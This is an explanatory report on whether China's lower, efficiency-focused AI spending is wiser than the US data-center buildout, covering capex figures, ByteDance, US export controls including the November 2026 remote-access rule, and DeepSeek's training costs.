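# Is China's lower-spending, efficiency-first approach to AI wiser than the US data-center buildout?

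## How much are US and Chinese companies spending on AI?

US technology companies are spending several times as much on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) as Chinese companies are. Some observers think China's lower spending is prudent and will spare it a bubble, while others see underinvestment, partly the result of US chip controls, that will make China lose its place at the front of the field. The size of the gap matters to both arguments, and it depends a good deal on which spending is counted.

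Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers and data centers. The biggest spenders are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta in the US, and Alibaba and Tencent in China. They are buying compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which depends mainly on the number and quality of chips. Training builds a model, while inference runs the finished model for users, so the cost of inference grows with use. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex, and it is negative when capex is the larger of the two. Export controls are US rules, in force since October 2022 and revised often, that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.

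### The totals

The four largest US spenders made about $410 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their forecasts for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bringing the total for the five companies to as much as $828 billion. These figures cover all of each company's capital spending, some of which has little to do with AI.

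Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) puts US data-center investment at around $800 billion in 2026 and China's AI capex at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), up 103% from 2025. On these figures, China's spending is about 17% of the US total, within Rhodium's own range of 15% to 20%. The rating agency Moody's found a similar gap using a different set of companies. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the Moody's report, China's leading technology firms spent about $65 billion in 2025 and will spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, compared with more than $785 billion in 2026 for the six largest US hyperscalers.

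Measured by growth, China's AI spending was much more restrained in 2025 than in 2026. Rhodium puts growth in China's AI capex at 33% in 2025 and 103% in 2026. The 103% growth implies spending of about 459 billion yuan in 2025, or $68 billion at the same exchange rate, which is 17% of what the four US companies spent that year. That share rose only to about 19% in 2026 because the four US companies also increased their spending by more than three-quarters. In dollars, the gap widened from roughly $340 billion to roughly $590 billion.

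Forecasts for 2027 show a similar gap. Rhodium expects more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in China, while several banks cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez expect AI capex to reach $1 trillion. Rhodium's forecast predates the US rules of November 2026 on renting advanced chips abroad. After those rules appeared, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term compute targets (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*).

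The two halves of Rhodium's ratio do not cover quite the same things. The US figure is an estimate of data-center investment across the country. The Chinese figure is AI infrastructure capex, and Rhodium built it largely from companies' own guidance. The firm describes its sample as 13 listed companies:

- the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- the telecom carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, together with the equipment maker Huawei (which is not in fact listed)
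- the AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data-center operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, is not among the 13. But Rhodium says ByteDance's increased budget is the biggest single contributor to this year's growth, which makes sense only if the 932 billion yuan includes at least some of that budget. How much it includes matters because ByteDance is probably China's largest spender.

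Capex also leaves out most rent. Moody's counted about $1.2 trillion of data-center lease commitments at the six largest US hyperscalers, more than $820 billion of it on leases that had not yet begun. Chinese companies rent too, at home and abroad. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, projects that the capacity Chinese hyperscalers lease overseas will double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That excludes the hundreds of thousands of AI chips they rent from Western cloud companies. Capex alone therefore understates the compute available to both sides, and it is hard to say which side it understates more.

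### Spending relative to company size

The share of income that Chinese companies commit is a better guide to whether they have been more cautious than the total, because a company with five times the revenue can spend five times as much without taking a bigger risk. The investment bank Jefferies calculated this share for the second quarter of 2026. Its figures here are second-hand and come from 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese finance site.

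| Jefferies' measure | Chinese cloud companies | US cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capex as a share of total sales, second quarter | 25% | 33% |
| Capex as a share of cloud revenue, second quarter | 176% | 130% |
| Capex as a share of cloud revenue, last four quarters | 111% | 119% |
| Growth in capex on a year earlier, second quarter | 105% | 88% |
| Growth in capex, last four quarters | 30% | 76% |

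Most of the gap in total spending comes from the size of the companies. Relative to sales, the Chinese companies were spending three-quarters as much as their US rivals, compared with 17% in total. Relative to cloud revenue, they spent more than their US rivals in that quarter and only slightly less over the year.

The second quarter was unusual, though. The combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu nearly doubled from the previous three months, to 126 billion yuan, and this kind of spending varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Alibaba's capex then fell from 67.8 billion yuan to 50.5 billion in the third quarter, which was 19% of its total sales and 83% of its cloud revenue, based on the revenue that 饶 reports. The four-quarter averages are more reliable, and they give some support to the view that Chinese companies are being cautious, because Chinese capex grew less than half as fast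 as American capex over that period.

Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure for China. Jefferies points out that Tencent and Alibaba use much of their compute inside their own businesses, to raise ad click rates or improve shopping recommendations. The resulting income isn't counted as cloud revenue, so the 176% ratio makes Chinese companies look more financially stretched than they are.

The gap between the two countries also looks smaller in data-center capacity than in spending. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and put the country's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, or about 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the US at the end of 2026. International Energy Agency figures cited by Caixin Global show a smaller gap, with 28 gigawatts in China and 52 in the US at the end of 2025. The agency expects 67 gigawatts in China and 100 in the US by 2030, which would widen the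 gap from 24 gigawatts to 33 even though China would grow faster in percentage terms. Land and construction cost less in China, which partly explains why the gap is smaller in capacity than in spending. But these figures don't measure the quality of the chips, and they count every kind of data center, including older ones that weren't built for AI. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity.

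### ByteDance

ByteDance, which runs TikTok, the Chinese video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, spends heavily on AI, contrary to the view that Chinese companies are thrifty. Because it is private, it does not publish quarterly accounts as its listed rivals do, and nearly every figure for its spending comes from either a broker's estimate or unnamed sources in news reports.

Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* cited an estimate by the broker Zheshang Securities that ByteDance spent 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 2024, nearly as much as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined. Zheshang expected ByteDance's spending to double to 160 billion yuan in 2025, including 90 billion yuan on computing power. In December 2025, two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the 2025 figure was 150 billion yuan, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn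 Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. They also described a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, which would be an increase of under 7%.

Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported on May 9 that ByteDance had raised its budget to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), again citing two unnamed people. One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and to rising memory chip prices, so part of the extra money was buying the same equipment at a higher price. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion for the year, more than double what it spent in 2025.

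In August, ByteDance was still only considering spending $70 billion, and had also discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions held up, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). That article is a Chinese account of a later Bloomberg report, on which ByteDance declined to comment. The $70 billion is an upper limit executives have discussed, and nobody has reported it as a settled budget.

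These reports are hard to reconcile. Memory prices cannot explain a jump from $30 billion to $70 billion in May, and $70 billion is more than three times 150 billion yuan, whereas Bloomberg's sources spoke of more than double. The sources were probably counting different things, and perhaps only one figure includes overseas projects. The Decoder listed a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data center in Finland among ByteDance's plans abroad.

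About half of the original 2026 budget, or 85 billion yuan, was for AI processors. None of these reports gives the split between Chinese chips and those of Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market, but they all describe a shift toward Chinese chips. Feng's sources said that ByteDance was giving domestic chips a larger share, to reduce its geopolitical risk and to follow Beijing's call to buy Chinese. Goldman Sachs described the same shift across the industry, where companies had traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capex on foreign chips. ByteDance also planned a test order of 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips, a model below Nvidia's best, at roughly $20,000 each if sales went ahead. That would come to $400 million, or about 3% of the processor budget.

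Crypto News Navigator, a minor site relaying the Financial Times, is the source for the test order. It also reported that ByteDance was spending billions of dollars on leased data centers abroad, where it could legally use Nvidia's most advanced chips, and booking the payments as operating costs. If that is right, the $23 billion plan left out much of ByteDance's best hardware. That hardware is also the most exposed to the November rules. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that with those rules, Washington moved to close off rented overseas data centers. The $70 billion and $100 billion figures both predate the rules.

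Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's delivered data-center capacity, which is close to 5 gigawatts based on their national total. ByteDance rents nearly all of it, so landlords pay for the buildings and ByteDance can put more of its own capital into the equipment inside. Renting also spreads the cost of ByteDance's expansion across other companies' accounts, and several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange.

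ByteDance funds this spending mainly from its very profitable advertising and e-commerce business. It earned roughly $50 billion in 2025, and Bloomberg's sources expected that profit to cover much of the enlarged budget. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose about 30% but net profit fell by a single-digit percentage, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) put the net margin at about 16.7%, down from 26% in 2023. A profit of $20 billion at that margin implies six-month revenue of about $120 billion. If the second half matched the first, capex of $70 billion would be about 29% of annual sales, between the Chinese and US figures in Jefferies' comparison, and capex of $30 billion would be under 13%.

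Private ownership probably also helps ByteDance. A listed company that lets its margin fall by more than a third in under three years has to defend the decision every quarter to shareholders who can sell. Tencent and Alibaba face this pressure. Their combined capex reached 131.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, and investors were unimpressed, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). ByteDance's owners can wait longer. But ByteDance cannot sell new shares on a stock exchange when profit falls short, and it has turned to banks instead, borrowing $29.6 billion in September, according to Dina's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026).

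All this makes the 17% ratio less certain. ByteDance's full $70 billion would be half of Rhodium's total for China. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had spent 208 billion yuan by the end of June, and third-quarter spending by Tencent and Alibaba brings that to about 340 billion. With ByteDance at $70 billion, only about 120 billion yuan would remain for the three companies' fourth-quarter spending and for the carriers, Huawei and everyone else. That looks too little, even if some of the hyperscalers' capex is unrelated to AI, so Rhodium may well have counted a smaller ByteDance budget. If it used $30 billion and ByteDance actually spends $70 billion, China's total rises to $179 billion, or 22% of the US figure. If Rhodium left ByteDance out altogether, the ratio would be about 26%.

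## Is China's lower spending a choice, or is it forced?

Chinese technology executives attributed their low AI spending in 2025 to efficiency. But US export controls kept the best chips out of China that year, so the low spending could have been either chosen or forced. Tencent is the most useful case because its executives argued most openly for restraint and its spending then rose sixfold.

### The case for choice

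In March 2025 Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors that the company needed fewer new GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) than it had expected. Tencent had assumed that each generation of language models would need more of them. Mitchell said it dropped that assumption because of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had reported training a strong model very cheaply. He said the industry was now getting "much higher productivity on a large language model training from existing GPUs" (DatacenterDynamics, 2025). He also said Chinese companies spent less than US ones because they put efficiency first, and that this didn't necessarily make their technology worse.

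Tencent still planned to spend more. Its president, Martin Lau, said capex would reach the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, up from 12% in 2024, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. Morningstar (2025) put the guidance at about 90 billion yuan ($12.5 billion), a rise of about 30%, and considered it more measured than the plans of rivals like Alibaba. Tencent's capex had more than tripled the year before, so its restraint consisted of increasing spending more slowly.

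Two facts support Mitchell's account. Tencent had cash to spare. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to buy back at least HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of its own shares, nearly as much as it meant to spend on capex. Tencent could also still legally buy the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, when Mitchell said the company needed fewer chips. The US began requiring a license for the H20 a month later.

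Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, warned in March 2025 that a bubble was starting to form in data-center construction. He worried that companies were building before they had customers, and he thought the sums under discussion in the US were larger than necessary. A month earlier, Alibaba had pledged about $53 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The pledge is compatible with his warning, since it came to less than $18 billion a year and Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion in 2025.

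But Alibaba soon became less cautious. By November 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, was telling analysts that he saw little risk of an AI bubble over the next three years and that the pledge might be too small. In September 2026 the company announced a target of 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity worldwide by 2032 (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*). That is more than four-fifths of the combined capacity of all data centers in China today. Alibaba's capital spending in the six months to September 2026 was 118 billion yuan, nearly twice the pace of its pledge.

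### What happened when chips became available

Rhodium Group attributes the fall in Tencent's 2025 capex to difficulty obtaining AI chips, at a time when Washington was sending conflicting signals about which ones it would allow. Tencent's managers gave a similar explanation in November 2025, when they said capex for the year would be below their guidance. If Tencent had simply needed fewer chips, it would have had no reason to blame the supply.

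Alibaba had learned the same lesson from DeepSeek as Tencent, but it kept spending. In the third quarter of 2025 it spent about 32 billion yuan, while Tencent spent about 13 billion. Some of that difference reflects their businesses, because Alibaba sells much more computing to outside customers. But Alibaba also had better access to chips, since it could design its own and more easily use data centers abroad.

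Chip supply improved in 2026. Rhodium reports that output rose at SMIC, China's largest foundry (a maker of chips designed by other companies), and that shipments of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, began in August. According to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026), Tencent's third-quarter capital spending rose 527% from a year earlier, to 81.4 billion yuan, and Alibaba's rose 60%, to 50.5 billion yuan. Tencent's capital spending was 39% of its revenue, up from about 7% a year earlier.

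This shows that Tencent had no lasting objection to spending heavily, but not that it had wanted to spend that much all along. The increase is measured against an unusually weak quarter, memory chips had become more expensive, and demand for AI had grown. Tencent had also decided to invest more in AI before the H200s arrived. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a transcript on the trading platform moomoo, it said it had spent 18 billion yuan that year on its Hunyuan models and Yuanbao chatbot. It expected to more than double its investment in new AI products in 2026.

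Tencent's plans and its chip supply both changed. Mitchell probably meant what he said in March 2025, when H20s were still on sale. By that autumn, the chip shortage was a better explanation for Tencent's low spending than the company's belief in efficiency.

### The controls, and the rule of November 2026

The US changed direction several times:

- October 2022: The first controls took effect, and Nvidia responded by making weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers.
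- April 2025: Washington required a license for the H20, which stopped sales.
- July 2025: Washington said it would let H20 sales resume. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.
- December 2025: President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. Shipments began only in August 2026.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips through data centers outside China.

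Some of the chip shortage was the Chinese government's choice. Its response to the H20 was meant to build up domestic suppliers, and Chinese companies had to live with the result.

Renting had been the main way around the controls, which covered chip shipments but not remote use. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that earlier rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said in its press release that the new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions.

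The department filed the rule on November 16 and it took effect on November 19. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a license if they know the center will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Operators have to count linked data centers together, so they can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

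That threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. Companies train frontier models, those at or near the most capable available anywhere, on tens of thousands of such chips. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, unless the buyer is US-owned.

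The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has suspended some of their orders and is steering them toward much older manufacturing processes, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The US government has therefore restricted both rented Nvidia chips and some of their Chinese replacements.

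#### Effects on Chinese companies

The smaller labs were the first to report delays. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. By the time Cornelißen wrote, it was aiming for the end of the year, and the rule could push the release into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its computing abroad, the gap between its major models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Nvidia chips outside China had been crucial to developing its predecessor, Kimi K3. All of this comes from unnamed insiders. The rule took effect on November 19, so it can't be the only reason Z.AI missed a November release, and Cornelißen also blames US labs' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' output.

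Tencent's executives expected the latest restrictions to affect training more than inference. Mitchell saw no effect on the cloud business, which mostly does inference and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau told analysts that the next version of Hunyuan would take longer to train and that "It sets everyone back in China." Eastmoney's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026) adds that Tencent expected to have less computing power, both in its own facilities and in rented ones.

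These remarks are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of what Mitchell said in 2025. If better methods had removed the need for more chips, losing access to some chips would not delay the next model. Efficiency has apparently helped Tencent more with running models than with training them.

Wu gave a similar warning on November 19, saying that Alibaba might lower its 20-gigawatt target and its capex with it, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He still expected investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, increased its output. He also said that cloud revenue growth, which had just reached 53%, could slow to 30–45% before recovering by 2028.

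Companies are already changing their budgets for 2027. AsiaOne reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year, and may now give Chinese suppliers up to half of its total budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, and three of AsiaOne's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. One expected Tencent's spending to fall. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Tencent will continue investing in compute until 2028, so any fall would probably be temporary. It would also be weak evidence of prudence, because these companies had budgeted for chips they may now be unable to get.

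### Do the controls backfire?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that US export controls would help China in the end, because engineers who could not buy American chips would learn to do more with less and build their own. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he said in Taipei in May 2025 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years.

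Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, having taken a $5.5 billion charge the month before, largely on H20s it could no longer sell. Huang's market-share figures show that Nvidia lost sales to Chinese rivals, but Chinese companies could be buying more from Huawei and still have less computing power overall than they would have had without the controls. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan replied that the administration had heard Nvidia's concerns but did not plan to loosen the restrictions on China, Axios reported.

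Better evidence for Huang's view comes from 2026. Lau predicted that the new rule would "speed up" the development of Chinese chips, and Huawei was already Tencent's largest domestic supplier. Wu said that Alibaba's progress with domestic computing was ahead of its expectations and that T-Head's chips could already train very large models. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that in September he had called T-Head's Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Wu has an interest here too, since Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

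Manufacturing limits count against Huang's argument, because good chip designs don't help much if nobody can make enough of the chips. SMIC has faced limits on expanding its output, and the November rule narrowed access to TSMC and Samsung. Wu himself does not expect T-Head's production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028, and training is slowing in the meantime.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) roughly quantifies the disagreement. It estimates the future ratio of AI compute in the US to compute available to Chinese companies, under two US policies and two growth rates for Chinese chip production. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent chips through US cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington would enforce the limits on renting, crack down on smuggling and withdraw licenses for the H200.

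| US lead in compute in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Huang's argument amounts to saying that stricter controls make Chinese output grow quickly. Even if he is right, and output would otherwise grow slowly, the controls don't reduce the US lead in computing power in 2030 on these estimates. The lead that year is five times under either policy, and in 2027 it is 12 times under the stricter controls compared with 7 times under the looser policy.

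The export controls could still backfire later. If China builds its own large chip industry, it would grow from a stronger base after 2030, and Washington would lose the leverage that comes from selling it chips. Huang also cared about this and wanted Chinese developers to work on American technology. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between its two scenarios.

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, amid a scandal over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for supplying compute to Chinese customers (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). The Commerce Department filed its new rule four days later. Huang's departure weakened the political case for looser controls, but it doesn't affect whether his argument was correct.

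### Does China's electricity supply make up for its lack of chips?

China generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice the US total of about 4,400, and some observers expect it to outbuild the US in data centers for that reason. If all data centers ran at full power for a year, China's 24 gigawatts of capacity would use about 2% of its generation, and the 56 gigawatts in the US would use about 11% of American generation. Both percentages are upper limits because data centers run below full power, but data centers clearly put far less strain on China's supply than on America's.

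China is also expanding its grid quickly. Everlyn and colleagues report that grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) from 2026 to 2030, about 40% more than in the previous five years. Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under 12 months, with few of the power constraints, labor shortages and protests that delay construction elsewhere. Another 20 gigawatts of data center capacity have scheduled completion dates, and companies have announced about 30 more. If companies built all of it, China would have around 74 gigawatts, well above what the US has today, although the US is building too.

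Electricity and data centers provide no computing power without chips. Cheap, plentiful power does help China run its own chips, which generally need more electricity than Nvidia's best for the same work. But matching a given amount of Nvidia computing also takes more of these weaker chips, and SMIC's limited output restricts how many are available.

If China could make or buy enough chips, the speed of building and powering data centers would matter much more, and China has the advantage there. Money might then become the tighter limit. Rhodium estimates that under strict controls, faster growth in Chinese chip production would cut the US lead in 2030 from 17 times to five times. On Wu's timetable for T-Head, Alibaba could start making fuller use of China's spare electricity with its own chips in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest.

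## Can efficiency make up for less computing power?

Efficiency can make up for part of a compute shortage, especially for a lab content to match the leaders some months late. Hopes that efficiency could do much more came from V3, a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024 after a training run that reportedly cost $5.6 million.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The figure comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company multiplied its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

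| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took DeepSeek about 54 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The company acknowledged that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs of different designs, algorithms and data. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to Congress in 2025, put the number of those earlier experiments in the hundreds.

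V3 needed few GPU-hours for its size partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but it uses only 37 billion for each token. Processing a token therefore takes roughly as much computation as in a model one-eighteenth the size.

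DeepSeek also made V3 cheaper to run. A language model stores information about the earlier text in a conversation in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new word. The cache takes up more memory as the conversation gets longer. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's compressed version is about 93% smaller than the standard one, so each chip can serve more users at once.

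None of this breaks the usual relationship between a model's size, its training data and the compute it needs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million. This match also makes DeepSeek's figure believable.

The dispute over DeepSeek's costs is mostly about what to count. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800, and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They estimated its total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it.

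The $5.6 million and $1.6 billion figures for DeepSeek can both be right. The $5.6 million is about two months' rent on 4% of the chips, for one training run. The $1.6 billion, which TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* presented as the true cost, is the price of the whole fleet of servers. US labs also spend far more on research than on any single training run.

DeepSeek did not at first disclose the cost of R1, the reasoning model it built on V3 and released in January 2025. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek reported that R1's additional training cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3.

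### Amodei's argument that chips still decide

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US lab that makes the Claude models, published a reply in January 2025 titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He competed with DeepSeek and campaigned for tighter export controls. His essay starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as labs use more compute to train them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

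Labs also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Amodei calls these compute multipliers. With a multiplier of 2, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that labs often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling by about three quarters a year.

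Amodei then applied this guess to V3. US labs had trained the models he compared it with roughly a year earlier, so an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much by the time of V3. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, by an amount equivalent to halving the compute, so it could have cost an eighth as much as they did and still been on trend. He said only that one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $45 million it would have cost eight times as much as V3, and at $30 million about five times.

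The calculation depends heavily on Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement a year. In 2020 his team estimated only 1.68-fold a year, counting algorithms alone. At that rate, an on-trend V3 would have cost about 30% as much as the US models, and DeepSeek's saving would look exceptional. Amodei thought progress had sped up considerably since 2020, and Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of about fourfold a year.

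He concluded that who led would still depend on chips. Better models are so valuable that labs spend what they save through efficiency on training them instead of buying fewer chips. US labs would also adopt DeepSeek's methods, and would benefit more from them because they had more compute. He repeated the point in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. His argument explains why an efficient lab with fewer chips would stay behind, but it doesn't show that staying slightly behind at much lower cost is a bad choice.

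Amodei was right that cheaper training wouldn't shrink budgets, and US capital spending has grown since then. He also expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and that period doesn't end for another year. In December 2026, Rhodium Group judged that models could not yet build their successors without human help but might be close to doing so.

He has so far been wrong about how quickly the leaders would pull away. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models only for a short time, until training costs rose. Eighteen months later, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the Chinese lab Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

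Amodei also expected the gap in chips between labs to grow greatly. In January 2025 he guessed that major US labs had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts a leading US lab's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. That would be a modest increase, though the two figures may refer to different Chinese labs. Renting probably helped limit the gap. Besides the smuggled and still-legal chips that Amodei's essay discussed, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad until the rules changed in November 2026.

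By September 2026 Amodei wanted the leading labs to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping build the next generation of AI. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each lab, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments.

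According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Bauschard objects that Amodei doesn't clearly define a lead, since China could have weaker models but use AI in more factories.

DeepSeek's savings came from talented engineers, but if AI does more of the research, labs with more chips can run more AI systems to look for new efficiencies. Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run. He expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). China's efficiency advantage, where it has one, may therefore be easier to copy than it was in 2025.

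### The Nvidia share fall and the Jevons paradox

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on January 27, 2025, a record one-day loss of $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could make a strong model with few chips, other companies would also buy fewer. Amodei called the fall baffling.

Greater efficiency could increase total use of computing power. This is called the Jevons paradox, and it happens when demand grows by more than enough to offset the savings on each use. For example, if the price of running a model falls to a quarter, total spending rises only if people use the model more than four times as much. If they use it six times as much, spending rises by half.

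Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox at the time, while his company was spending heavily on data centers. Patel and colleagues thought the idea was overused but closer to the truth than the fear of overcapacity. They pointed out that demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

If a leaked transcript is accurate, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that halving or doubling the company's prices would hardly change how much people used its models, because everyone could already afford them. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published the transcript as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”*. If Liang was right, further price cuts would reduce spending on those models. But he was talking about existing models and fairly small price changes, and demand could still grow if better models made new uses possible. Amodei's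 argument was about spending on training, which doesn't depend on users responding to lower prices.

AI spending has risen enormously in both countries since January 2025, but that alone doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Companies were already planning to spend more before the share fall, memory chips have become more expensive, and labs are competing to train better models. To test the paradox properly, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI if prices had stayed high.

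### How large are the gaps in compute and capability?

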